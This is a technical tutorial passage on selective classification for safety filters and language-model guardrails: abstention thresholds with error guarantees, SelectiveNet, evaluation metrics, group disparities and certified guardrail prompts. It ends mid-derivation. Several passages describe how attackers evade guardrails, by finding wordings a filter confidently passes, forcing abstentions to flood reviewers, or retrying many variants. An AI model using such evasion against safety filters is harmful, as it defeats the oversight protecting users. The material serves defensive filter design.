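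Selective risk, in the last column, stays at zero up to 40% coverage, jumps to 20% at 50%, falls to 12.5% at 80% and climbs to 30% at full coverage. The jump comes from one confident miss. The filter then answers three more requests correctly, so selective risk falls while coverage rises. An operator who wants a selective risk below 15% should therefore answer 80% of the requests. Answering only 50% would give lower coverage and a higher risk.

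### A threshold with a guarantee

A classifier's error rate on ten items is weak evidence of its error rate on the next thousand. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to pick a threshold that keeps selective risk on new data below a target with high probability. Their method takes an already trained network and adds only the selection function.

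Geifman and El-Yaniv use softmax response as the confidence score. The last layer of a classifying network, the softmax layer, gives each class a positive number, and the numbers sum to 1. Softmax response is the largest of them. Their method only needs a higher score to go with a lower chance of error, so the numbers don't have to be real probabilities, which critics say they aren't. They compared softmax response with MC-dropout, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off and treats an answer that varies a lot as uncertain. On small images, the two gave almost the same curves of error rate against coverage. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, softmax response had an error rate of 10% at 60% coverage, and MC-dropout had more than 20%.

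To choose the threshold, the algorithm uses a calibration set of, say, 5,000 labelled images that the network didn't train on. It sorts them by confidence and first tries the threshold that accepts the top half. It counts the network's errors among the accepted images and computes an upper bound on the true error rate. If the bound is below the target, the algorithm lowers the threshold to accept more images. Otherwise, it raises the threshold. Each step halves the remaining range, so 13 steps are enough.

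The bound comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of errors in a series of independent trials. If the network accepted $n$ images and got $e$ of them wrong, the bound is the value of $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta' .$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $e$ errors or fewer when the true error rate is $b$. If the true rate were higher than $b$, the chance of a result this good would be below $\delta'$. The algorithm uses the data 13 times, and each use could give a misleadingly good result, so it sets $\delta'$ to $\delta/13$, where $\delta$ is the total allowed chance of failure.

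Geifman and El-Yaniv set $\delta$ to 0.001, so the network has to answer 943 calibration images without an error before the bound on its error rate falls below 1%. It has to answer about 9,500 without an error to bring the bound below 0.1%.

The algorithm guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, selective risk on new data is no higher than the bound. If $\delta = 0.001$ and a thousand teams each collected their own calibration set and ran the algorithm, on average at most one would get a classifier whose selective risk exceeds its bound. The bound limits the average error rate, so it doesn't guarantee that any one image is classified correctly.

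The search assumes that selective risk rises with coverage, but the ten requests show that it doesn't always. The guarantee is still valid because the bound holds at all 13 steps at once, but the algorithm may end up with less coverage than it could have had.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000. They ran two standard networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and used half of each validation set for calibration and the other half for testing. The table gives some of their results. In the last row, an answer counts as correct if the true category is among the network's five best guesses.

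| Task and network | Target error | Coverage on test images | Measured selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.87% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 10% | 59.5% | 9.38% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 10% | 65.0% | 9.88% |
| ImageNet, five guesses, ResNet-50 | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% |

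The CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 6.5% of images when it must answer every time, so abstaining on about a fifth of them cuts the error rate on the rest to a seventh of that. On harder tasks, meeting the same target error rate requires abstaining far more often. Measured selective risk stayed below the target in all 38 reported runs.

The printed bounds are tighter than the ones the formula gives, though. In the first CIFAR-10 run, the network accepted about 3,911 calibration images and got about 31 wrong. The formula gives a bound of about 1.5% for those counts, but the table lists 0.99%. For the five-guess ImageNet result in the last row, which the abstract gives as a guaranteed 2%, the formula gives about 2.3%. The measured error rates are unaffected, so the method looks sound. A team that needs the guarantee should compute its own bound and expect somewhat lower coverage than reported.

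### When new data differ from the calibration data

The proof assumes that the calibration images and all later images are independent draws from one distribution. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested what happens when this assumption fails. They trained a classifier on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it on blurred or otherwise corrupted ones. They also trained a cancer detector on some hospitals' slides and tested it on another's. The larger the shift, the further the classifier fell below the best curve that its accuracy allows. It no longer singled out the hard items for abstention, and it was often wrong with high confidence.

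This problem is worse for a safety filter, because attackers choose their requests after studying the filter. An attacker can look for a wording of a harmful request that the filter confidently labels benign, then send it repeatedly. Suppose a filter has a true selective risk of 1% on ordinary traffic, and such requests grow to 5% of what it answers. Its selective risk is then $0.95 \times 1\% + 5\%$, or 5.95%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which bounds the risk only on the original distribution of requests.

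Adding known attacks to the calibration set helps only if future attacks are similar and arrive in similar proportions. Even if the operator recalibrates every week, the attacker can adapt each time. A certificate, by contrast, applies to one input at a time and doesn't depend on how often such inputs arrive.

Attackers can also manipulate the confidence score. The algorithm bounds the error rate on the items it answers but does not guarantee any level of coverage, so an attacker who can make a harmful request confusing to the classifier can force an abstention. If the system lets such requests through, abstaining has the same effect as labeling them benign. If it escalates them, the attacker can flood the reviewers.

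### Training the classifier and the selection function together

Geifman and El-Yaniv ended their 2017 paper by asking whether one could train $f$ and $g$ at the same time, and answered the question in *SelectiveNet* (2019). They motivate it with two students facing an exam of ten questions, one per topic, of which each student may choose five. Alice studies only the five easiest topics and Bob studies all ten. Alice will probably do better, and a network trained with the option of skipping 30% of the images should likewise be able to do better by concentrating on the rest.

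SelectiveNet has a shared body that turns an image into a list of numbers, and three heads that take the list as input. The prediction head $f$ is the classifier. The selection head $g$ outputs a number between 0 and 1. The auxiliary head $h$ learns the same classification task as $f$ and is used only during training.

The designer picks a target coverage $c$ before training starts. The network then minimises

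$$\alpha\left[\hat r(f,g)+\lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\;c-\hat\phi(g)\bigr)^2\right]+(1-\alpha)\,\hat r(h).$$

The first term, $\hat r(f,g)$, is the average loss of the prediction head with each image weighted by $g$. The network can lower it by giving hard images a small weight. Minimizing this term alone would shrink coverage to a few easy images, so the second term adds a penalty whenever the average weight, $\hat\phi(g)$, falls below the target. With the paper's setting of $\lambda = 32$, a network with 60% coverage and a 70% target gets a penalty of $32 \times 0.1^2 = 0.32$. Coverage above the target adds no penalty. The last term is the auxiliary head's ordinary loss over all images, and the setting $\alpha = 0.5$ gives it the same weight as the sum of the first two terms.

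The auxiliary head $h$ has to classify every training image, so the body learns from all of them. Without $h$, the body would learn only from the images the selection head chooses. The selection head starts choosing before the body has learned to recognise even simple shapes and textures, so the network would overfit to a poor subset.

The network answers when $g$ is above 0.5, but its coverage often misses the target. On CIFAR-10, a network with a target of 70% covered 77% of test images, and one with a target of 95% covered 91%. Softmax response missed by more, covering 60% and 82% at the same two targets, because Geifman and El-Yaniv set its threshold on the training images, where a network is more confident than on test images.

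The fix is to compute $g$ on a fresh set of images and move the threshold to the value that accepts the target share of them. The images need no labels, since coverage depends only on $g$. With 5,000 images, the true coverage is within 2.8 percentage points of the target with probability 99.9%. This suits a filter, because unlabelled traffic is readily available and the operator can update the threshold as often as they like.

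The table gives selective risk on CIFAR-10, in percent, after this adjustment.

| Coverage | Softmax response | MC-dropout | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.79 |
| 95% | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.16 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.92 | 2.43 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 1.08 | 0.86 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

SelectiveNet has the lowest risk at every coverage below 100%. The relative gain is largest at low coverage, where few errors remain. On 7,000 answered test images, errors fell from 29 (0.42%) to 22 (0.32%). On photographs of cats and dogs, selective risk at 80% coverage fell from 0.68% to 0.35%. On house numbers, there was no difference at 95% coverage and a small difference at lower coverage. On a regression task, predicting the strength of concrete from its ingredients, SelectiveNet's squared error at 70% coverage was 27.9, compared with 33.7 for MC-dropout.

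SelectiveNet needs a separate network for each target coverage, which is a drawback for an operator whose review budget changes. To test how much this matters, Geifman and El-Yaniv trained networks for five target coverages and then adjusted the threshold of each to reach all five. Changing the coverage by ten points did little harm. A network trained for 80% and run at 90% had a selective risk of 2.40%, about the same as the 2.43% of the network trained for 90%. Changing it by twenty points was less safe, since a network trained for 90% and run at 70% had a risk of 0.51%, higher than that of plain softmax response.

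### Where the gain comes from

SelectiveNet trains the classifier in a new way and adds a head that decides which inputs to answer. Experiments from 2022 separated these two effects by training with SelectiveNet's loss, ignoring the selection head, and choosing which inputs to answer by the classifier's own scores. This gave clearly lower selective risk than using the head, at every coverage and on every dataset tested, without extra computation. The selection head was worse at identifying the network's mistakes, so SelectiveNet's gain over softmax response must have come from the training. In the same work, adding a training term based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the network spreads its scores over the classes, improved results further.

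*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) includes such a hybrid in its comparison, a network with a SelectiveNet-type loss that selects by softmax response. The paper also describes a drawback of adding a selection function afterwards, because labelled examples used for calibration can't be used for training, and the random split affects both parts.

Other methods add abstention as an extra class. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) describes one of them, Deep Gamblers, which turns a task with $C$ classes into one with $C+1$. The network's score for the extra class serves as the selection function, and the designer sets a threshold on it.

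These findings mean that someone who already runs a safety filter can get a decent selection function from its existing scores. Training the filter may be a better use of effort than building a separate module to predict its mistakes.

### What limits a selective classifier

Rabanser and Papernot ask how good a selective classifier with a given accuracy could be. If a classifier is right on 70% of items and its confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one, it makes no errors up to 70% coverage. Past that point its answers include errors, and its accuracy at coverage $c$ is $0.7/c$. The filter in the ten-request example has 70% accuracy, and its curve matches this ideal at 80% coverage and above. It falls short only between 50% and 70% coverage, because of the confident miss.

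Rabanser and Papernot prove that such shortfalls have five sources: ambiguous items that even the best classifier would sometimes get wrong, a model too simple for the task, a confidence score that ranks items badly, a small test sample, and imperfect training or shifted data. In their experiments, noisy labels and weak models each produced large shortfalls. For a safety filter, ambiguous items include requests on which the policy itself is unclear, and a bigger model won't stop the filter from abstaining on them.

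A common remedy is to recalibrate the network with temperature scaling, which divides its raw scores by a constant so that its confidence matches its accuracy. On CIFAR-100 this made the confidence figures much more accurate but left the gap about the same. If a correction preserves the order of the scores, the classifier accepts the same items at each coverage. Deep ensembles reduced the gap most. They average several networks trained from different starting points, which reorders the items.

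For filters, however, correcting the scores for the share of harmful requests in traffic can change the order of confidence, even though it preserves the order of $p$, the probability of harm. A filter's confidence is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, so it is 90% for a request with a harm score of 90% and 80% for one with a score of 20%. If the scores come from a balanced training set and harmful requests are 1% of traffic, the true probabilities of harm are 8.3% and 0.25%. The filter should then classify both requests as benign, with 91.7% confidence for the first and 99.75% for the second, so the second now has the higher confidence.

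Rabanser and Papernot also give a test in which an operator trains a second model to predict, from the classifier's internal features, where the classifier will be wrong. If the second model predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the ranking has room to improve. They analyze only the case where all errors are equally bad and leave errors of unequal severity to future work.

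### One number for a whole curve

Risk–coverage curves can cross, so researchers often compare classifiers by the area under the curve, or AURC. On a test set, this is the average selective risk across the coverage levels. For the ten requests it is 0.116.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that this average is misleading. Selective risk at a fixed threshold is the right figure to give someone whose item the system has answered. But averaging it over thresholds gives far too much weight to errors on the most confident items, because at low coverage a single error is divided by a handful of items.

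Three invented classifiers show the effect. Each labels ten items, numbered from most to least confident. Ranking quality is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Positions of the errors | Accuracy | Ranking quality | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| 5 and 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.11 |
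| 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

The top two classifiers are equally accurate and rank equally well, but one has twice the AURC of the other. The classifier in the bottom row is less accurate and ranks worse than the one in the top row, but has a better AURC. Traub and colleagues call this a failure of monotonicity, because a metric should improve when accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same.

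Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive the exact weight of each error in AURC. An error on an item whose confidence is higher than that of a share $G$ of all items has weight $-\ln(1-G)$. The weight is 0.69 in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 at the 99th percentile, and it has no upper limit. They also show that the usual estimate of AURC from a finite test set is biased, although the bias vanishes as the set grows.

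Traub and colleagues propose replacing selective risk with what they call generalized risk, the share of all items that the classifier answers wrongly. It is the numerator of selective risk, and the same quantity that Chow plotted as the error rate in 1970. The area under its curve is the AUGRC in the last column. An error now has weight $G$, so one at the very top counts twice as much as one in the middle. On a large test set, with accuracy $a$ and ranking quality $q$,

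$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-q)\,a\,(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2 .$$

Better ranking or higher accuracy always lowers it. The second term is what remains when the ranking is perfect.

The choice of metric affects which methods rank highest. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets with both metrics, and the top three differed on five of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, AURC ranked a version of MC-dropout above Deep Gamblers, although Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and better confidence ranking. This happened because of a few of the most confident of Deep Gamblers' 446 errors. Traub and colleagues found that the images behind those few errors were highly ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

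AURC gives confident misses extra weight through a logarithm that comes from dividing by coverage, which has no connection to the harm a miss does. Extra weight could be justified for safety filters because a confident miss never reaches a handling rule, which arguably makes it the worst kind. But filter benchmarks contain many contested labels, as the Qwen Team's results on ToxicChat and Aegis show, and a few "confident misses" may be benign requests that an annotator marked as harmful. An operator who believes confident misses deserve extra weight should base that weight on the harm a miss does.

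The area under the curve also averages over thresholds nobody would use. A filter that answers only 10% of traffic is useless, but that part of the curve counts as much as any other. Traub and colleagues suggest computing a partial area over the relevant range.

### Coverage ignores class

Selective risk, generalized risk and both areas count an abstention on a harmful request the same as one on a harmless request. This weakness matters more for safety filters than for photo classifiers.

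Suppose the filter that passes everything, with coverage of 100% and selective risk of 1%, receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. We add a selection function that abstains on 90 of the harmful requests and 10 of the benign ones. Coverage falls to 99%, and the filter makes 10 errors in 9,900 answers, a selective risk of about 0.1%. A tenfold reduction in risk for one point of coverage would look excellent on any risk–coverage curve, but the curve is the same whether the system passes or blocks abstentions. If it passes them, all 100 harmful requests still get through. If it blocks them, it stops 90 harmful requests and only 10 benign ones, which would make it a very good filter.

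This can happen without bad faith. When harmful requests are rare, the uncertain items are disproportionately harmful. Chow's rule with $t = 0.1$ abstains when the probability of harm is between 10% and 90%. If 1% of traffic is harmful, every item in that range is at least ten times as likely to be harmful as the average request. Even a filter that follows the rule perfectly will tend to classify a smaller share of harmful requests than of benign ones. The invented filter with 411 abstentions does the same, and its overall coverage of 95.9% doesn't show the difference.

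Training can produce a SelectiveNet that abstains on every harmful request. Suppose a team trains one on traffic that is 1% harmful, with a target coverage of 95%. The network can meet the target with a selective risk of zero by abstaining on all the harmful requests, plus benign requests that make up another 4% of traffic, and labelling the rest benign. The selection head then acts as the detector, and the prediction head can give every request the same label. The auxiliary head doesn't prevent this, because it affects only what the body learns.

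Weighting a miss 100 times as heavily as a false block makes things worse, because it strengthens the incentive to abstain on harmful requests while abstentions still carry no penalty. A designer could instead set a minimum coverage for each class, or train on a balanced set so that the harmful half is too large to abstain on entirely. Adding a penalty for each abstention, as Chow did, also works if the penalty reflects how the handling rule treats abstentions.

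The binomial bound also doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives, and Geifman and El-Yaniv name control over the two as an open problem. Part of this problem is easy to solve once the rule for handling abstentions is fixed. If the system blocks every abstention, a harmful request gets through only if the filter labels it benign, so the operator can fix the threshold in advance, test the filter on harmful requests alone and apply the bound to the misses. With $\delta = 0.001$, showing that the miss rate is below 5% takes 135 harmful requests without a miss, and showing that it is below 1% takes 688. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a team would have to label about 69,000 random requests to find 688 harmful ones, and the result would hold only as long as attackers kept sending the same kind of request.

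## Risk–coverage curves measured on language-model guardrails

Geifman and El-Yaniv measured their curves on photographs. In *CorrectGuard*, three Microsoft researchers measure them on language-model guardrails. They start from the problem that privacy terms in contracts often forbid an operator's staff to read customers' inputs, so the staff cannot check whether the guardrail's decisions are right. A commercial guardrail may also return only "attack" or "benign", which leaves the operator without a confidence score on which to set a threshold.

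The second model, which the researchers call a correctness model, produces the missing score from only the input and the verdict. The guardrail serves as the classifier $f$, and the correctness model serves as the selection function $g$.

### Three guardrails, thirteen datasets

The researchers tested three open-weight guardrails but used only their verdicts, as if they were closed products. They ran them on 46,505 items from 13 public datasets, which include harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training), instructions hidden in documents and ordinary questions. To imitate unlabelled traffic, they trained each correctness model on twelve datasets and tested it on the thirteenth, repeating this until each dataset had been held out once.

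| Guardrail | Accuracy | Harmful items missed | Benign items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 59% | 10% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 49% | 6% |

These averages weight each dataset equally. They imply that roughly 60% of the test material is harmful and about nine in ten of the guardrails' errors are misses.

### Correctness models that rank, and ones that only give a verdict

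The table shows how much more often each type of correctness model was right than a baseline that trusted every verdict. Where a type had several versions, the table gives the best one for each guardrail.

| Correctness model | Output | Gain on Granite Guardian | Gain on Qwen3Guard | Gain on GPT-OSS-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples | verdict | 25.8 points | 11.2 | 13.6 |
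| Fine-tuned smaller language model | score | 14.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Small network reading embeddings | score | 14.4 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Small network reading fingerprints | score | 0.9 | −0.5 | 3.1 |

GPT-5.4 did best but answers only "correct" or "incorrect", because the interface the researchers used does not return probabilities. An operator can abstain whenever it answers "incorrect", but has no threshold to vary and so cannot draw a risk–coverage curve. Because a guardrail has only two labels, reversing every verdict that GPT-5.4 calls incorrect gives a filter exactly as accurate as GPT-5.4's judgements. On the items where Granite Guardian is right 58% of the time, that filter is right 84% of the time. An operator who can afford to run GPT-5.4 on every item may therefore not need to abstain.

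The other models give scores that can rank decisions. For the fine-tuned models, the score comes from the probabilities of the words for "correct" and "incorrect". The small networks take either an embedding or a fingerprint as input. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. A fingerprint keeps only the sign of each of those numbers and adds noise to make the text hard to recover.

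The scores are poor estimates of the probability that a verdict is correct. On held-out data, the average gap between the predicted and actual share of correct verdicts was at least 20 percentage points for every pairing, so an operator can't get 15% risk by setting the threshold at 0.85 and has to find the right threshold on labelled data. The scores are better at ranking verdicts. The chance that a correct verdict scores higher than a wrong one was 0.78 for the best pairing, the fine-tuned Phi-4 with GPT-OSS-Safeguard, and 0.55 for the worst, where random scores would give 0.5.

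### What the curves show

If a system abstains at random, its selective risk equals the guardrail's error rate at every coverage, so its AURC equals that error rate too. This baseline is 0.33 to 0.44 for the three guardrails. The best correctness model for each guardrail lowers the AURC to between 0.17 and 0.22.

The best models retain 37.5% to 52.0% of the guardrails' decisions at an observed risk of 15%, and 23.8% to 36.1% at 10%. At 10% risk, the fingerprint model retains 14.4% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's decisions and less than 2% of the other two guardrails', so hiding the text from machines as well as people removes most of the benefit.

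The guardrails' error rates account for much of the limit on coverage. Even a perfect ranking would retain only 66% to 79% of decisions at 15% risk. Better correctness models could bring coverage closer to that maximum, and a more accurate guardrail would raise the maximum.

The curves may also make the method look better than it is, because *CorrectGuard* pooled all 13 datasets before ranking. A correctness model can then lower the risk by accepting every decision on an easy dataset, even if it cannot tell right decisions from wrong ones within any dataset. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as content moderators, checks for this. When the moderators answered only the half of the items on which they were most confident, the error rate of Qwen2.5-32B fell from 13.6% to 4.4%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 46.4% to 33.2%. Ranking the items within each benchmark and then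 averaging gave 4.9% for Qwen2.5-32B, so little of its gain came from picking easy benchmarks. However, *Safety-Flag* ranks items by the moderators' own confidence, and *CorrectGuard* does not report within-dataset results for its curves.

Results varied widely across the 13 held-out datasets. The GPT-5.4 versions did better than always trusting Granite Guardian on 10 or 11 of them, but better than always trusting Qwen3Guard on only 6 to 8. They brought no improvement on LLMail, a set of emails with hidden instructions, or on OpenOrca, a set of ordinary questions. Every OpenOrca item is benign, so a guardrail that rarely blocks benign items makes few errors there to correct. An operator who isn't allowed to read the traffic can't tell which dataset it resembles, which makes it hard to follow the researchers' advice to choose the threshold from validated risk–coverage results.

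### What 15% risk means in use

The system retains 37.5% to 52.0% of its decisions, so it abstains on 48.0% to 62.5% of items. When it abstains on more than half, the rule for handling abstentions decides more items than the guardrail does.

Suppose GPT-OSS-Safeguard receives 1,000 items, 600 of them harmful. At the error rates above, it misses 294 harmful items and blocks 24 benign ones. If a correctness model retains 400 of these decisions, 60 of them wrong, coverage is 40% and selective risk is 15%. At least 36 of the 60 errors must be misses, because the guardrail made only 24 false blocks. If 55 are misses, and the 340 correct decisions are split evenly between blocks and passes, then 24% of the retained passes are harmful items and 3% of the retained blocks are benign ones. The 15% selective risk is a weighted average of these two rates.

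The 600 abstentions contain 375 harmful items and 225 benign ones. The reviewer in the last row blocks 90% of the harmful items and 5% of the benign ones.

| Treatment of the 600 abstentions | Miss rate | False-block rate | Review load |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the guardrail decides all 1,000 items | 49% | 6% | 0% |
| Pass | 72% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Block | 9% | 58% | 0% |
| Escalate to the reviewer | 15% | 4% | 60% |

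The last three rows all have a selective risk of 15%. For any filter, letting abstained items through is less safe than having no correctness model, because it releases harmful items the guardrail would have blocked and stops none of those it missed. Blocking the abstained items makes the filter unusable for ordinary users. Escalation has good figures, but someone has to review 60% of the traffic. The Microsoft researchers suggest sending doubtful decisions to a stronger automated evaluator where the privacy rules allow it.

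The share of harmful content in the test data also affects the curve. In the example, 93% of the guardrail's blocks are right but only 56% of its passes are, so a correctness model trained on such data would tend to score blocks higher than passes. If only 1% of real traffic is harmful and the guardrail's two error rates stay the same, 99.5% of its passes are right but only 8% of its blocks are. The correctness model would then tend to retain blocks, most of which are wrong, ahead of passes. Correcting the scores for the new mix requires them to be reasonably good probabilities, and they aren't.

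### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

A filter may do much worse on some kinds of text than on others, and abstaining on uncertain items doesn't always improve its accuracy on the text it handles worst. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets, including CivilComments, a set of 448,000 online comments that the classifier had to label as toxic or not. They grouped the items in each dataset by the true label and by a feature that classifiers tend to wrongly rely on. For CivilComments, that feature was whether the comment mentions Christianity.

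Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers abstained more, but accuracy on the worst group did not always rise. On CivilComments it sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and on a task of recognising hair colour in celebrity photographs it fell steadily. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% as coverage fell from 100% to 50%. Accuracy on the next-worst group in that task rose from 77% to 95% over the same range.

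To measure the effect of which items a classifier answers, Jones and colleagues built a reference that keeps as many right and wrong predictions as the real classifier but picks them at random from each kind, regardless of group. The real classifiers did substantially worse than the reference on the worst group.

Abstaining can lower a group's accuracy when the classifier makes confident mistakes on that group. Jones and colleagues give each item a margin, which is the classifier's confidence, made negative if the answer is wrong. Abstention removes the items with margins near zero. They prove that if the distribution of a group's margins is symmetric and meets a mild condition on its shape, as a bell curve does, the group's accuracy rises with abstention when it starts above 50% and falls when it starts below.

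Granite Guardian is right on 41% of harmful items, which is below that line. Suppose its margins on harmful and benign items follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, centered to give 41% accuracy on harmful items and 90% on benign ones, and that 60% of items are harmful. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below one standard deviation, it answers 45% of the items and its overall accuracy rises from 61% to 69%. On the harmful items it answers, accuracy falls from 41% to 33%, a drop that the overall risk–coverage curve does not show.

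Training can reduce the problem. Jones and colleagues trained classifiers with group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. These classifiers started with similar accuracy on every group, and the worst groups then improved with abstention about as fast as the reference. On CivilComments two groups still improved slowly, apparently because of doubtful labels. When Jones and colleagues removed the comments that only 50% to 60% of annotators had called toxic, the curves followed the general pattern. Group DRO needs group labels during training, which developers don't always have.

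Jones and colleagues leave the fairness of unequal coverage to future work, but unequal coverage may be the larger problem for a filter that blocks every comment it abstains on. If such a filter abstains on 20% of harmless comments that mention a religion and 5% of other harmless comments, abstention alone blocks the first group four times as often, however accurate the filter is on the comments it answers.

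An operator can also demand a separate guarantee for each group, but this takes many labelled examples. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many are needed to guarantee that at least 90% of answers are right. With a true error rate of 5% and an 80% chance of obtaining the guarantee, a single group needs 179 answered and labelled examples. If the guarantees for fifty groups must all hold at once, each group needs 450. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the 10% limit, each of the fifty needs 13,407. Small groups will often get no guarantee, so the system must abstain on everything in them.

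### A guarantee over all harmful traffic

Priye and colleagues certify the error rate among answered items. In one test, a gate automatically blocks comments from CivilComments. With a 90% target and three groups, the gate could act on about 87% of the blocks the classifier proposed. The guarantee covers only the decisions the gate acts on, so a toxic comment that the classifier never proposed to block doesn't count toward the certified error rate.

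In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) certify the miss rate instead. Their guardrail is a general-purpose language model instructed by its system prompt to reply BLOCK or ALLOW. It gives no score, so the developer can adjust only the wording of the prompt.

The simpler procedure, CPS, writes 20 candidate prompts using training data, then runs each on separate labelled examples. It counts the malicious examples each prompt misses and computes a binomial upper bound on the true miss rate, of the kind Geifman and El-Yaniv used. CPS allows a 10% total chance of failure, so each of the 20 prompts is allowed 0.5%. Among the prompts whose bound is below the limit, it picks the one that lets the most benign items through.

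The bound is stricter when there are fewer examples. For Deepset, a small set of prompt injections, Jawad and colleagues had 149 malicious examples for this step. To certify a miss rate below 10%, a prompt can miss at most 5 of them, or 3.4%. With the 903 examples from BIPIA, a larger set of instructions hidden in documents, it can miss about 7.4%. In 4 of 12 settings, CPS found no prompt it could certify. Jawad and colleagues say that the procedure "abstains" in that case, meaning that the developer has no certified prompt to deploy, not that the filter abstains on a request.

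The second procedure, CRISP, repeatedly rewrites prompts based on the results. Tuning prompts on the same examples that certify them would normally invalidate the guarantee, so CRISP receives only coarse feedback from those examples and applies a penalty for each failed check. It found a certified prompt in all 12 settings. Jawad and colleagues then drew 50 new splits of BIPIA and reran CRISP on each with a 20% limit on the miss rate. It certified a prompt on 49 of them, and the miss rate on test data was below the limit every time, averaging 9%.

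The miss rate counts only malicious items, so unlike selective risk, the guarantee doesn't depend on how common they are. If the judge's reply is neither BLOCK nor ALLOW, Jawad and colleagues' code treats it as ALLOW, so such a reply to a malicious item counts as a miss and the certificate covers it. They left test items out of every rate when the model provider's own content filter refused them, but this happened only three times each on two of the four datasets, too few to matter.

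On BIPIA with the 20% limit and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, CRISP's prompt missed 11% of the malicious items and let 86% of the benign ones through. At those rates, 10,000 items of which 100 are malicious would produce 11 misses and 1,386 false blocks. Only 6% of the blocks would be correct, far short of the target if the guardrail had to be right on 90% of them. The two guarantees bound different mistakes, and each can be met trivially, since a filter that blocks everything misses nothing and one that blocks only the most blatant items may never block wrongly. Jawad and colleagues list joint control of misses and false blocks as an open problem.

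Both guarantees assume that future traffic resembles the labelled sample. In one of Priye and colleagues' tests, requests outside the system's scope grew to 30% of traffic, and the share of right answers fell to 75%. Reweighting the data restored that share to 93.5%, but coverage fell to 45.5%.

Attackers who can retry pose a further problem. Jawad and colleagues took 30 malicious items from BIPIA and let an attacker submit up to 100 variants of each, counting the attack as successful if the judge allowed any of them. A prompt optimised for average performance failed on 80% of the items. CRISP's prompt with a 10% limit failed on at most two of the 30 (7%), although the certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts. In the main test, CRISP's prompt for the same judge and limit blocked 42% of benign items.

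## Randomized smoothing, a certified method that can abstain

A certificate still holds for its input when an attacker changes the traffic, unlike the binomial guarantees on error rates and miss rates. Randomized smoothing produces certificates for networks of any size by taking a vote, and abstains when the vote is too close. Later work builds on the version of the method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019).

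### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed classifier $g$ from an ordinary classifier $f$, called the base classifier. To label an image, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy and runs $f$ on all of them. The smoothed classifier returns the class that $f$ chooses most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ is heavy. A network trained only on clean images would do badly on such copies, so Cohen and colleagues trained $f$ on noisy ones.

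A small change to the original picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies a little. Most of the new cloud overlaps with the old one, so a large majority of votes can't turn into a minority.

The label of $g$ depends on the share of votes over all possible noise, which nobody can calculate exactly for a neural network. A real system estimates that share from a limited number of noisy copies and abstains when the estimate is too uncertain.

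### How far the label holds

The certified radius is a distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A distance of 1 is enough to change one colour value from 0 to full brightness, or a thousand colour values by 8 steps out of 255 each.

With two classes, let $p_A$ be the share of noisy copies of an image that $f$ labels $A$, and assume it is above one half. Then $g$ also returns $A$ for every image closer than

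$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it. If 90% of the copies vote $A$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, so noise of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64.

The proof looks for the least favourable $f$ that is consistent with the vote. Someone has shifted the image by $\delta$, and all we know is that $f$ labelled 90% of the copies around the original as $A$. The $f$ that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with $A$ on the side that the cloud is leaving. In that case only the distance along the shift matters. The boundary starts $1.28\,\sigma$ ahead of the centre of the cloud, and the share of votes for $A$ after the shift is

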